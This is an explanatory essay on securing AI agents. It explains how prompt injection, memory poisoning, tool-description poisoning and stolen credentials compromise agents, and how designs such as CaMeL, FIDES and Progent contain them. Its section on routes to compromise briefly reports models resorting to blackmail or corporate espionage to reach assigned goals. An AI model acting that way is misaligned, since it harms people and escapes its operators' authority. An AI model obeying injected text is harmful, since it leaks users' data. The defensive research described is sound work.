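# Proactive and reactive defences for AI agent systems

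## What proactive and reactive mean for agent systems

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, memory and credentials. Depending on what its operator allows, it may read a mailbox, edit files, run code or pay invoices, and an attacker who gains influence over the agent gains some of those powers. A proactive defence works whether or not anyone notices the attack. For example, an agent without access to the payroll database cannot leak the payroll, even if an attacker has completely fooled it. A reactive defence works only after a person or a program notices an attack. An alarm may prompt the operator to shut the agent down, or the operator may use what they learn from the attack to build protection against later ones.

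Security writers use "proactive" and "reactive" in several senses, and a defence that fits one sense of either word usually fits the others. With agents, even an ordinary defence can be proactive in one sense and reactive in another, so it helps to understand the parts of an agent and the course of an attack before defining the terms.

### The parts of an agent and the routes to compromise

The model only takes in text or images and produces text. The harness, the ordinary software around the model, passes it inputs, runs the tool calls it requests and enforces limits. Tools are the functions through which the agent interacts with the outside world, such as a browser, a command line or a payment service. Memory is what the agent keeps between steps and sessions, such as a running transcript or a searchable store of documents. Credentials are the passwords, keys and tokens that other systems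 accept as proof that the agent may act.

*A Survey on Agentic Security* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2025), a review of 274 papers, breaks the agent's loop into eight stages. An agent with an invoice to pay would parse the request (perception), look up the supplier in its memory (retrieval), judge whether the invoice is valid (reasoning), divide the job into steps (planning) and choose a tool call (action selection). The harness then carries out the call (execution), the agent reads the result (observation), and it may check its own output before finishing (reflection). Simple agents skip some of these stages. The gap between action selection and execution is the important one for defence, because the harness can refuse a call there regardless of the reasoning that produced it.

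An agent system is compromised once an attacker, or the agent itself acting outside its authority, has influence or access that the operator did not grant. The most studied route is prompt injection, in which the agent obeys text in the data it reads as if it were an instruction. *Agentic AI Security* (Chhabra, Datta and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes direct injection, where the user is the attacker and types the hostile instruction, from indirect injection, where a third party hides it in a web page, a document or an email. Its example of indirect injection is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot assistant that became public in mid-2025. An attacker could get Copilot to send sensitive data out of the organisation by emailing a crafted prompt, without the recipient clicking on anything.

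An attacker can also take a slower route by planting a false record in the agent's memory and waiting for the agent to retrieve it in a later session. Shahriar and colleagues describe one such attack, MINJA, which uses ordinary queries to an agent whose users share a memory, so the attacker never needs permission to write to it. The harmful action then happens in a different conversation from the one in which the record was stored.

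A malicious tool or software package can compromise an agent before the agent reads any task. Agents choose tools partly by reading their descriptions, which may contain instructions. In MCPTox, a test that poisoned the descriptions of real tools built on the Model Context Protocol (a common standard for connecting tools to agents), the attack succeeded up to 72.8% of the time.

Stolen credentials are the most ordinary route. Someone who holds the agent's access token can call the same services directly, without deceiving the model. One route can also lead to another. Chhabra and colleagues report an experiment in which a single hostile trigger, hidden in the structure of trustworthy web pages, led browsing agents to reveal login details for many platforms.

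The remaining route to compromise involves no attacker. An agent may exceed its authority because a user's request was vague, because a long conversation has drifted, or because the model pursues its goal by means the operator never approved. Chhabra and colleagues cite Anthropic researchers who observed models resorting to blackmail or corporate espionage to fulfil their assigned goals. This can reasonably be counted as compromise because, as in an attack, a system with real permissions is doing something nobody authorised. However, there is no hostile email or poisoned file to serve as a warning.

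### From compromise to recovery

Suppose an email plants a false bank account number in the memory of an invoice-paying agent at noon on Monday (compromise). On Wednesday the agent sends money to that account (first harm). At noon on Friday an accountant spots the payment (detection), and an hour later the operator revokes the agent's keys (containment). Over the following week the operator cleans the memory, checks the other payments and puts the agent back to work (recovery).

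The time from compromise to detection is the detection lag, which incident reports also call dwell time. The response time runs from detection until the compromised agent can do no more harm. Together they make up the exposure window:

exposure window = detection lag + response time

In the example, the lag is four days and the response takes an hour, so the window is four days and one hour. Halving the response time would shorten the window by thirty minutes. Containment generally means limiting what a compromised agent can reach or change. An operator can impose these limits in advance, as with a cap on payments, or after detection, as in the example. On the timeline, "containment" means the moment when the limits leave the agent no way to do further harm.

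Detection sometimes precedes the first harm, and some compromises never lead to harm. Published results show that attack success rates can fall sharply between an intermediate step and the end of an attack. In AgentPoison, an attack on the documents an agent retrieves, the agent fetched the poisoned material in 81.2% of trials, but the attack ran to completion in 62.6%. On WASP, a benchmark for web agents, attacks succeeded up to 85.7% of the time at an intermediate point and 16.7% of the time end to end. Shahriar and colleagues cite these figures to warn against comparing success rates that different papers measured at different points. The figures also show that a defence can still be useful after an attack has begun to work.

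Conventional incident handling starts only once an attack is detected. In the sequence that Shahriar and colleagues adapt from guidance by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), detection is followed by triage, remediation and then response. For agents, the harder period to handle is before detection, when the attacker already has influence but a reactive defence has nothing to react to.

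### Three distinctions under one pair of words

Calling a defence proactive may mean that it acts before any harm occurs, that its designers built it in from the start, or that it does not depend on recognising the attack. The differences are easy to miss because a single defence, such as withholding the payroll database key from an agent, can fit all three meanings.

Timing is the most natural way to distinguish proactive from reactive defences, but the least useful for planning. A monitor that watches outgoing payments may stop the first fraudulent transfer or only the tenth, so the same software can count as proactive in one attack and reactive in another, and nobody can say in advance which it will be.

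The history below suggests that a defence's cost and quality depend a good deal on whether it was there from the beginning, but its behaviour depends little on this. If two operators install the same permission check, one at launch and the other a year later, their agents have equal protection once both checks are in place. Research on attacks against machine-learning systems uses the terms in a related way. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) calls security reactive when designers learn from past attacks, and proactive when they identify threats, simulate the attacks and devise countermeasures before deployment. This is a sensible definition of how designers work, but a designer who follows the proactive cycle faithfully may still build a product that can respond only to attacks it recognises.

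The definitions at the start of this section distinguish defences by whether they depend on recognising an attack. A proactive defence therefore works throughout the detection lag, while a reactive one starts only after it. The distinction also affects what an adaptive attacker, one who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, will try. If the defence tries to tell hostile requests from honest ones, the attacker can win by making hostile requests look honest. Otherwise, the attacker must find a flaw in the enforcement or do damage within the limits of what the agent may legitimately do.

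A defence is proactive if it would have behaved the same way had the request been innocent. It still has to recognise something, but it recognises an action, not whether the request behind it is hostile. A rule against payments to unlisted accounts, for example, blocks a fraud, an honest mistake and a legitimate payment to a new supplier alike. Such rules therefore block some innocent requests, and researchers measure this loss as a fall in utility, the share of legitimate tasks the agent still completes.

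### Five hard cases

The table applies the three distinctions to defences that people commonly file under the wrong heading, or under both.

| Defence | Acts before harm? | Built in or added? | Needs the attack to be recognised? | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input filter | Yes, when it works | Either | Yes | Reactive |
| Rule that blocks a forbidden tool call | Yes | Either | No | Proactive |
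| Patch | Too late for the attack that revealed the flaw | Added | Yes, once | Reactive to that attack, proactive against repeats |
| Red-team exercise | Yes | Either | Yes, in rehearsal | Depends on what the operator builds from it |
| Shutdown switch | Sometimes | Built in | Yes | Reactive |

An input filter checks each email or web page before the model processes it. It compares the text with known attack patterns, or uses a classifier to estimate how likely the text is to contain an injected instruction, and withholds whatever scores too high. Most people call the filter preventive because of this timing, but it works by detecting attacks and responding to them, with almost no lag. If it misses an attack, the text reaches the model and the filter provides no further protection against it.

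Email spam went through this cycle long before agents existed. Biggio and Roli describe how spammers in 2005 began to put their messages inside images, which text filters could not read. Defenders responded with signatures of known spam images and software that extracted text from pictures. Spammers then added random noise to the images, and defenders moved on to classifiers that used low-level visual features. Each filter acted before the reader saw the message, but worked only until spammers changed what spam looked like. A filter that stripped every image from every email would have been proactive. It would have stopped this particular trick, but it would also have removed images that readers wanted.

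A rule that blocks a forbidden tool call is proactive, even though it acts late in the loop, when the model may already have read the injected text and requested the harmful action. The harness blocks the call because the agent lacks permission for that action, so the defence works even if nobody detects the attack. If the harness instead uses a second model to check whether each call looks malicious, the defence is reactive because it depends on recognising the attack. This is true even though the check happens at the same point and may enforce the same written policy. A fixed rule can also contribute to reactive defence, since an operator may discover the attack by reading the log of refusals.

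Whether a patch is reactive or proactive depends on the attack. It is reactive to the attack that revealed the flaw, which it comes too late to stop, but proactive against later attacks on the same flaw, which it blocks without anyone having to notice them, like any other built-in limit. If the developer found the flaw by reading the code rather than through an attack, the patch is proactive from the start. A patch does not fix the other flaws in a system. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report for the US Air Force, describes a large system whose operators repaired it after a team of authorised attackers had broken in. The repair involved more than 250 changes to the operating system and took 10 to 15 person-years, including testing. A second team then broke in with less than one person-week of work.

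Schell (1979), in *Computer Security*, gives a similar account of Multics, an operating system with the best security design his team had met. Its manufacturer, Honeywell, corrected every implementation flaw the team had reported, and the team broke in again through a flaw that the corrections had introduced. Earlier, the team had planted a trap door of fewer than ten instructions in the master copy of the system so that it could return after a repair. Honeywell could not find the trap door even when it knew that it existed and how it worked. Fixing the original flaw therefore does not remove an attacker who is already inside. Schell's and Anderson's accounts are not independent, since Schell managed the Air Force programme that produced Anderson's report, but they describe specific episodes.

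Red-team exercises, in which friendly attackers try to break a system before hostile ones do, are close to the core of what Biggio and Roli mean by proactive. An exercise only produces knowledge, and how the operator uses it determines whether the resulting defence is proactive or reactive. Removing a permission the team abused is proactive, while adding the team's phrases to a filter is reactive. Anderson also noted that the results depend heavily on the team's skill. He wrote that no known team had yet failed to break in, and that such a failure would show only that the system's security is unknown.

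A shutdown switch built in from the first day is still a reactive defence, because it does nothing until somebody has a reason to press it. By contrast, credentials that expire on a schedule cut off an intruder even if nobody has noticed the intrusion. Audit logs are also reactive. They are part of the original design, but they protect a system only if someone reads them and acts, and an intruder may alter them first. Schell's team found that Multics had recorded their unauthorised access, and they edited the record to remove every trace of it.

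Training a model to give its operator's instructions priority over text from tools is hard to classify as proactive or reactive. The defence is proactive if the model goes by where the text came from, but if the model has learned what attacks tend to look like, the defence is a filter inside the model and therefore reactive. An operator usually cannot tell from the outside which the model is doing, and it may well be doing some of each.

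### Where the distinction comes from

The argument for building security in, rather than repairing what attackers break, is as old as shared computers. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to use the same machine at the same time. Existing protection was mostly guards, locks and encrypted lines around a trusted group of users. Anderson's panel pointed out that none of this helps against a malicious user who has a legitimate account and can run his own programs. An indirect prompt injection puts an agent's operator in a comparable position, because the hostile text arrives through a channel the agent is supposed to read.

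The panel called patching known faults "futile" as a way to reach the security the Air Force wanted, and roughly estimated the cost of the alternatives. Breaking into a typical existing system would cost an attacker less than $3,000. Repairing its known flaws would cost about $500,000 and raise the attacker's cost to $8,000. Selective rebuilding would cost $1.5 million to $2.5 million and raise it to $100,000 or more. A complete redesign would cost around $10 million, and the panel expected it to block the attack altogether. The first figures were based on experience with actual break-ins, but the argument depends mostly on the estimate for a complete redesign, which was a forecast about a system that nobody had built.

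The panel wanted a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks each time a program tries to use data, a device or another program whether it has permission to do so on a list. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. A harness that checks each tool call against a fixed list of permissions works in a similar way. A language model cannot serve as its own reference monitor by this standard, because text from an attacker can change its behaviour and nobody can test it completely.

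*A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (1994) calls the rejected approach "penetrate and patch" and describes it as the basis of early computer security, when analysts looked for flaws and tried to remove them, but in most cases never finished.

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) set out eight general design principles and wrote that the usefulness of protection mechanisms depends on a system's ability to prevent violations. Several of these principles reappear in agent security almost unchanged. In the lecture slides *Design Principles for Security-conscious Systems*, least privilege means to "operate with the minimal set of powers needed", complete mediation means that the system checks every access to every object for authority, and fail-safe defaults mean that access is based on permission rather than exclusion. None of these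 requires anyone to spot an attacker. Detection and repair are still needed, however, because Saltzer and Schroeder found that even systems designed with security as an important objective contained flaws that let people bypass the controls, and that no complete method existed for excluding such flaws from large general-purpose systems.

The word "agent" had a different meaning when it came into this debate in the 1990s. *Mobile Agent Security* (Jansen and Karygiannis, 1999) defines a mobile agent as a program that can suspend itself on one computer, move to another and resume there. These agents contained no language model. Designers had to protect the host computer from hostile agents and, unusually, also protect agents from hostile hosts, which could read and alter everything the agents carried.

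Tomas Sander and Christian Tschudin proposed using encrypted functions to prevent tampering. The NIST guide by Jansen and Karygiannis explains the idea with an example. Alex has a function *f* and wants Barb's computer to apply it to her input *x* without learning what *f* is. He encrypts the function to get E(*f*), writes a program that computes E(*f*), and sends that program with his agent. Barb runs it on *x* and returns the output, which Alex decrypts to obtain *f*(*x*). Barb's machine never holds the unencrypted function, so the protection works whether or not Alex suspects her. The difficulty was finding encryption schemes that could handle arbitrary functions, and even a perfect scheme would not stop Barb from refusing to run the agent or from running it repeatedly to see what it does.

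*Cryptographic Traces for Mobile Agents* (Vigna, 1998) proposes a way to detect hosts that cheat. Each host logs the operations the agent performs there and submits a cryptographic fingerprint of the log that the host cannot later disown. If the results look suspicious, the agent's owner requests the full logs, checks them against the fingerprints and identifies the host that cheated. The NIST guide notes two weaknesses: the logs are bulky, and checking begins only after something has aroused suspicion. A host that cheats without arousing suspicion may therefore never be checked.

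According to the guide, protection for hosts emphasised prevention, while protection for agents leaned towards detection. A host could isolate a visiting program, but an agent was under the complete control of the machine running it and could at best find out afterwards what had been done to it. NIST withdrew the guide in 2018 because computing had become much more complex than the environment it covered, but the reasoning still holds up, since designers relied on detection where they had no workable means of prevention.

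### Counting the defences

Research on today's agents appears to favour prevention heavily, though how heavily depends on how prevention is defined. Shahriar and colleagues found 92 papers that propose or evaluate at least one defence for agents. The paper's main defence intervenes before the model's computation in 72 of them (78.3%) and after it in 20 (21.7%). They label this comparison "proactive vs. reactive".

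They divide defences at a point in the agent's loop. Input filters, hardened prompts and safety training count as "before", even though a filter has to recognise the attack. Checks of proposed actions against a policy count as "after", even when the policy is fixed and doesn't depend on recognising an attack. Defences in the "after" group can still act before harm is done. AgentSentry, which is reactive on either definition, looks for signs that an outside instruction has shifted the agent's intent and aims to remove the contaminated reasoning before the agent acts on it.

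The survey does not sort the papers by whether their defences depend on recognising an attack, but its other figures allow a rough bound. Forty-nine of the 92 papers use a second language model to monitor inputs or proposed actions. Only 20 papers fall in the "after" group, so at least 29 of the 72 in the "before" group must include such a monitor, possibly as a secondary component. A good part of the apparent lead for prevention therefore involves software that has to spot the attack. Methods closer to proactive defence as defined here are less common. Limiting the agent to the permissions its task requires appears in 32.6% of the papers, and sandboxes or formal proofs about what the agent can do appear in 27.2%. These categories overlap, so the shares cannot be added together, and they count papers, which may not reflect what operators have installed.

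## How agents are built to resist attack

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email a budget draft to Bob, using the address in the notes from yesterday's meeting. The assistant can read notes and files and send email. Eve, who attended the meeting from another company, could edit the notes and has added a line that gives her own address as Bob's new one and tells the assistant to send the salary file there too. If the assistant obeys, Eve gets both the draft and the salary file. Sending the salary file is an extra action that the user never requested, and designers can rule it out fairly cleanly. The false address is harder to rule out, because the user told the assistant to take the address from the notes.

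### Why designers put the protection outside the model

The model receives the user's request and the meeting notes as parts of one text, and all of that text affects which action it chooses next. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes instructions and data as sharing the same context, whether the data are web pages, files or tool descriptions.

Developers can mark untrusted text, for instance by re-encoding it, and tell the model not to obey anything marked. Dongol (2026) shows in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* that marking alone guarantees nothing. If the marking loses no information, then for any model that obeys an attacker's unmarked instruction, there is a possible model that obeys the marked version in the same way. Marking therefore works only if the actual model doesn't obey marked instructions, which is what is in doubt. The argument is about a worst-case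 model, so marking may still reduce how often real models obey such instructions.

A model that ignored every instruction in its data would also be a poor agent. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that has to summarise an issue from a software project's issue list. The agent finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which the user probably wanted. Agents also have to adjust what they do when they read tool documentation. Whether such a change is welcome depends on where the new instruction came from and how far it departs from the task. Current agents have no reliable record of where their instructions came from.

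The trusted computing base is the set of components that a system's security depends on, and security engineers normally build it from predictable parts. In most agents it includes the model, which may answer the same prompt differently each time. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that even if a model correctly refuses forbidden requests 99% of the time, attackers can search for inputs that fall in the other 1%. They think it may be impossible to build provable defences on such a base. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) note in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that, after more than a decade of work, researchers have still not solved the problem of images altered to fool computer vision.

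This doesn't rule out a future model that can separate instructions from data, but it is a good reason not to rely on one now. Designers therefore assume that Eve's line will fool whichever model reads it, and try to limit the consequences. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues propose that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

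### Two models with different powers

Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, proposed an assistant with two models. The privileged model receives the user's request, plans the work and can call tools, but never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text but has no tools. An orchestrator, which is ordinary software, passes values between them. In the version that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe, the privileged model handles untrusted values only by name. The example would run as follows:

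1. The privileged model requests yesterday's notes. The orchestrator fetches them, stores them as $NOTES, and gives the privileged model only that name.
2. The privileged model asks the quarantined model to find Bob's address in $NOTES. The quarantined model reads Eve's line along with everything else.
3. The orchestrator stores the answer as $ADDRESS, again without showing it to the privileged model.
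4. The privileged model requests an email to $ADDRESS with the budget draft attached. The orchestrator fills in the real address and sends the email.

Eve's line cannot get the salary file sent to her. It may fool the quarantined model completely, but that model cannot open the file or send anything, and the privileged model, which could do both, never reads the line. But if the quarantined model returns Eve's address, the orchestrator still sends her the draft. Checking that the answer has the form of an email address would not help, because hers does.

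The risk grows if the quarantined model also handles sensitive data. If the user wants a covering note based on both the draft and the meeting notes, Eve's line could make the quarantined model copy figures from the draft into the note in invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe this attack on an email assistant, and add that the text could also contain new injections aimed at the user's colleagues.

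### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind researchers introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), adds a way to control the values that pass between the models. Willison welcomed it as a fix for a flaw in his own pattern. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, who later extended CaMeL in *CaMeLoT* (2026), say the flaw is that isolating the planner does not stop an attacker from manipulating the data that go into a correctly chosen tool call.

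The trusted model in CaMeL writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted form of Python, using only the user's request. For the example, the plan might be:

```
notes   = read_notes("yesterday")
address = quarantined_model("Find Bob's email address", notes)
draft   = read_file("budget_draft")
send_email(to=address, attachment=draft)
```

An interpreter, also ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls. It attaches two tags to each value: *Sources* records where the value came from, and *Readers* records who may see it. The address's sources are the notes and the quarantined model. The draft's readers might be the user, Bob and the finance team. The quarantined model does not control the tags, so Eve's line can change the address but cannot make it look as if the user had typed it.

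Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short function that checks the tool, its arguments and their tags, then returns "allow" or "deny" with a reason. An operator could require that every recipient's address come from a trusted source. This would block the email to Eve, but it would also block a legitimate email to Bob, because even his real address comes from the notes. Alternatively, the operator could require that every recipient be someone allowed to read the draft. This would block the email to Eve and allow the one to Bob, provided somebody had already recorded that Bob may read the draft. TechSpot reports that CaMeL can also ask the user to confirm a risky action instead of blocking it.

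| Step | What does it | What Eve's line can change |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the plan | Trusted model | Nothing, because the plan exists before anything reads the notes |
| Reading the notes | Interpreter | Nothing about the step, though its result contains her line |
| Finding the address | Quarantined model | The answer |
| Reading the draft | Interpreter | Nothing, because the plan names the file |
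| Checking the email | Policy function | The address under test, but not its tags or the policy |
| Sending the email | Interpreter | The recipient, if the policy allows the new address |

CaMeL can stop the false address only if the operator writes a policy that does so. Both policies above are proactive, since neither depends on recognising Eve's line as an attack.

CaMeL checks a call only when the program reaches it, so the agent's earlier work may be wasted if the call is blocked. CaMeLoT, developed by Nikolaou and colleagues, examines the plan before it runs. It maps the program's possible steps and ranks each value by its origin. Values fixed in the plan are the most trusted, followed by the user's input, the output of outside tools and the output of the quarantined model. A value computed from several others is trusted only as much as the least trusted of them. Software for checking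 logical statements then tests rules against every path through the map. Given a rule that emails may go only to trusted recipients, CaMeLoT would reject the example plan before the agent opened the notes, and return the path that broke the rule so that the trusted model could try a different plan.

This approach also allows rules about a whole run, such as a requirement that the agent resolve or escalate every security incident before it finishes. CaMeL's own policies apply to one call at a time and cannot easily express such rules. Anything that depends on actual values, such as whether Bob is among the draft's readers, still cannot be checked until the program runs. CaMeLoT also simplifies loops in a way that may block some safe plans. More basically, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even restricted Python keeps features, such as types that can change while the program runs,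 that make advance analysis difficult and prevent strong guarantees about where information goes.

### Information-flow labels in FIDES

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built FIDES at Microsoft on an older idea from computer security. Each piece of data has one label for integrity, trusted or untrusted, and another for confidentiality, public or secret. Data computed from several inputs take the more restrictive label of each kind. In the example the meeting notes count as public, because Eve already has them:

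| Data | Integrity | Confidentiality |
|---|---|---|
| User's request | Trusted | Public |
| Meeting notes | Untrusted | Public |
| Budget draft | Trusted | Secret |
| Covering note based on the notes and the draft | Untrusted | Secret |

Two policies use these labels. The first allows a consequential tool call only if the decision to make it and all its arguments are trusted. The second allows data to leave only if every recipient is permitted to read it. For the second policy, FIDES can replace the label "secret" with a list of permitted readers. If Ann, Bob and Carol may read one document and Bob, Carol and Dan may read another, only Bob and Carol may read text based on both.

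If a single model does everything, the first policy is very restrictive. Once the model has read the notes, its whole conversation is untrusted, and so is every later call it requests, so the assistant would be safe from Eve but couldn't send any email. FIDES avoids some of this by storing a tool's result in a named variable whenever adding it to the conversation would make the label more restrictive. The main model never reads the notes, so its decision to send an email remains trusted, but the address in the variable is still untrusted. Costa and colleagues suggest a finer policy that allows an untrusted message but requires a trusted recipient. This policy would also block the email in the example, whether or not there was an attack.

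One way round the problem is to limit the answers a quarantined model can give. FIDES can force the answer into a fixed form and add that form to the label. A yes-or-no answer gives hostile text at most one bit of influence, so a policy may allow it even from an untrusted source. In the example, an operator could make the quarantined model choose from the user's eight saved contacts, which would work only if Bob is one of them. Eve's line would then have at most three bits of influence. It could still cause the draft to go to the wrong contact, but not to Eve unless she is also a saved contact.

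Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of tracking satisfies a property called explicit secrecy. The property rules out direct flows, in which a secret, or something computed from it, goes into a tool call that an attacker can see. It does not cover information that an attacker infers from which calls the agent makes. If the assistant emails a contractor only when the budget exceeds a certain sum, the contractor learns something about the budget even if the email doesn't mention it. Preventing this as well would more or less mean banning every publicly visible tool call after the agent has read anything secret, which Costa and colleagues consider too restrictive.

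### Privilege rules in Progent

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) leaves the agent unchanged and checks each of its tool calls against a policy. The policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The check applies the forbidding rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. For example, a policy might allow the agent to read yesterday's notes and to send emails whose only attachment is the budget draft. If the agent tries to send the salary file, the call matches no rule, so the agent gets an error message and can carry on with the rest of the task.

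Writing such a policy for every request would be tedious, so a language model drafts it from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. This brings back a model that Eve might fool. Progent therefore compares each proposed policy with the current one, using a solver that settles the logical question exactly. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, a change is a narrowing when

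A(new policy) ⊆ A(current policy)

Progent automatically applies any change that narrows the set of permitted calls. It treats every other change as an expansion, which needs approval from a person or a predefined rule. Shi and colleagues call the result monotonic confinement, meaning that the set can't grow without approval.

If Eve's line leads the drafting model to permit the salary file, the solver reports an expansion. The false address is again harder to handle. If the first policy lets the draft go to any address, restricting it to the address in the notes is a narrowing, which Progent applies automatically even if that address is Eve's. This gives her no new permissions, but the first policy already allowed the draft to be sent to her. If the first policy permits no email at all, adding an address is an expansion, and whoever approves it has to know which address is Bob's.

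Xiang, Zagieboylo and colleagues (2026), in *Architecting Secure AI Agents*, object that Progent lets the model that updates its policy read unrestricted outside text, which leaves that model open to adaptive attacks. The solver limits such attacks only to the extent that the approver refuses bad expansions. Operators can set Progent to approve every expansion automatically, which leaves the guarantee with no practical force.

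### Simpler designs for narrower jobs

An agent with a narrow job can often do without labels or a solver. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can give reliable guarantees with current models, and recommend restricting what each agent can do. They describe six design patterns. One pairs a privileged model with a quarantined one. In another, the agent writes its plan as code, as in CaMeL. The table lists the other four.

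| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Text in the results has no effect on the model |
| Plan then execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads untrusted data | Change what goes into those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Change the answer about its own document |
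| Context minimisation | The harness removes the user's prompt once the model has turned it into a query | Affect the query, but not the reply based on its results |

An agent that commits to a list of tools can still be manipulated into misusing them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider a file assistant that commits to two harmless commands, one for finding files and one for moving them. Hostile text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive. In the budget example, a plan to "read a file, then email it" would not protect the salary file if the model that chooses the file had read Eve's line. CaMeL's plan protects it better because it names the file in advance.

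The map-reduce pattern suits jobs with many similar documents. If an agent has to collect this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department, a separate model can examine each file and return only a yes or no on whether it is an invoice. An attacker can still get a malicious file onto the list, but could do the same by submitting a fake invoice. Context minimisation suits cases where the user may be the attacker. If a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds an instruction to give a large discount, the harness can keep the resulting database query and delete the customer's words before the model writes its reply.

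### What a formal guarantee covers

These designs are all meant to keep hostile text from doing harm, but "harm" is hard to define exactly. The classical standard for secrecy is noninterference, under which nothing an attacker sees may depend on secret data. The budget assistant fails this standard even when it works as intended, because it has to email a secret document to an address it takes from notes that Eve can edit.

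Dongol proposes a standard that allows for this. The agents he considers fix their plan before they read anything untrusted, and all their tool calls and untrusted reads go through a monitor. He compares the deployed agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and monitor but a model that never obeys untrusted text. The deployed agent is secure relative to the reference agent if an attacker can use it to learn only what the reference agent could also reveal.

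To make this precise, let Sec(r) be the secrets in a run r, Act(r) the attacker's inputs and Obs(r) what the attacker observes. Two runs r₁ and r₂ leak the pair of secrets (s₁, s₂) if

Sec(r₁) = s₁, Sec(r₂) = s₂, Act(r₁) = Act(r₂) and Obs(r₁) ≠ Obs(r₂)

Two runs of an agent leak a pair of secrets if the attacker does the same thing in both runs and the responses show which secret the agent held. The deployed agent is relatively secure if, whenever two of its runs leak a pair of secrets, two runs of the reference agent with the same starting memory and trusted inputs leak that pair too. The attacker may need different inputs to make the reference agent leak.

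Without protection, the budget assistant fails this test because Eve's line makes it send her the salary file, which the reference agent never sends, whatever the notes contain. Losing the budget draft does not count as a leak caused by the injection. The reference agent sends the draft to whichever address the notes list as Bob's, so Eve could get it by writing a false address, without any instruction to the model. Similarly, for an assistant that sends the user's calendar to anyone who requests a meeting, Dongol accepts an injection that obtains the calendar but not one that also obtains a password reset code.

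His main positive result, the fence theorem, is that every plan is relatively secure if a monitor withdraws every tool that an injected instruction could call, does so at the first untrusted read and never restores them. The monitor has to withdraw the tools before the read because the model may act on an instruction at any moment afterwards. The theorem assumes that each injected instruction produces a single call and that the times at which the model obeys are fixed in advance. It also assumes that the attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing, and it does not count a difference in the number of messages as a leak.

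This monitor would not work for the budget assistant, which needs to send an email after reading the notes. The definition of relative security would not reveal the problem, because the reference agent has the same monitor and fails at the same task. As Dongol notes, a monitor that refuses everything is relatively secure, so developers have to test separately whether the agent still does its job.

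An agent that must act after reading untrusted text can ask the user for approval. If the user approves only "one email", Eve's injected line can use that approval to send the salary file before the plan sends the draft. Approving the exact email, including its recipient and contents, prevents this because only that email can go out. Dongol proves that exact approval is secure against an attacker who cannot observe timing, provided the model eventually stops obeying injected instructions. An attacker who can time the messages may still learn a little.

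Dongol also examines agents with a privileged and a quarantined model. In his example, the quarantined model receives the user's private notes and an attacker's email and drafts a reply. Without tags, it can leak the notes by quoting them in the reply. With tags like CaMeL's, the agent is secure however the quarantined model behaves, but the monitor blocks even a harmless reply, because the private notes were an input to it. In a third version, the plan sends the attacker 1 or 0, depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public, so they pass the check, but the choice between them can reveal a fact about the notes. CaMeL has a stricter mode designed to close this channel, which Dongol leaves to future work.

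Claude Code, an AI programming tool, helped to generate the proofs, and the proof checker Isabelle verified them all, in about 31,600 lines. The mathematics is therefore about as certain as mathematics gets. Whether it applies to a particular product depends on seven assumptions about the software:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan, and the model cannot skip or change its steps.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
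- Untrusted text enters the model's context only after the monitor has allowed the read.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker cannot see the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps.
- A new session clears everything the model has kept from untrusted text.
- The attacker cannot write to the sources that the plan treats as trusted.

Real products break some of the assumptions behind these designs. In an attack known as SpAIware, a web page or document made ChatGPT store an instruction in its long-term memory. Later conversations loaded that instruction, so starting a new session did not remove it. A calendar that accepts invitations from outsiders is not a trusted source. If an assistant's reply makes the user's screen load an image from the attacker's server, the attacker can observe a step meant to be internal.

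The definition covers only leaks, so an agent that deletes files or pays a false invoice can still count as relatively secure. It also depends on which secrets an attacker could tell apart with some input, not on how much the attacker learns from one attempt. If a task lets the attacker guess a password and answers "right" or "wrong", an injection that reveals the whole password passes the test, because a suitable guess could have distinguished any two passwords. Dongol's stricter version rejects this injection because it does not allow the reference agent's inputs to depend on the secret.

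### What remains open

Suppose the user had only asked the assistant what the meeting decided about the budget. Eve could add a line to the notes that makes the quarantined model report a decision nobody made. The answer would look ordinary, and the assistant would make no forbidden call. CaMeL's tags would correctly show that the answer came from the notes, but not whether it was true. Shi and colleagues exclude attacks on an agent's text output from Progent's scope. FIDES treats replies to the user as harmless by default, although Costa and colleagues note that an operator can apply policies to them too.

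Attackers can also manipulate choices that the agent is allowed to make. If a user asks for a hotel room, a hotel's description may contain an instruction to always book that hotel. A rule that permits bookings will permit this one, since the user asked for a booking. Shi and colleagues also exclude such attacks, because the attacks need no privilege beyond what the task requires.

The trusted planner can be a weak point too. Most of these designs assume that the user's request is safe, but users sometimes paste in text from an attacker's website without noticing what it contains. FIDES also assumes that tool descriptions are trustworthy. Li and colleagues consider agents that load tool descriptions and reusable skills from outside suppliers into their planning context. Hostile text in this material can influence the plan itself, and an interpreter that follows the plan faithfully does not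 prevent that.

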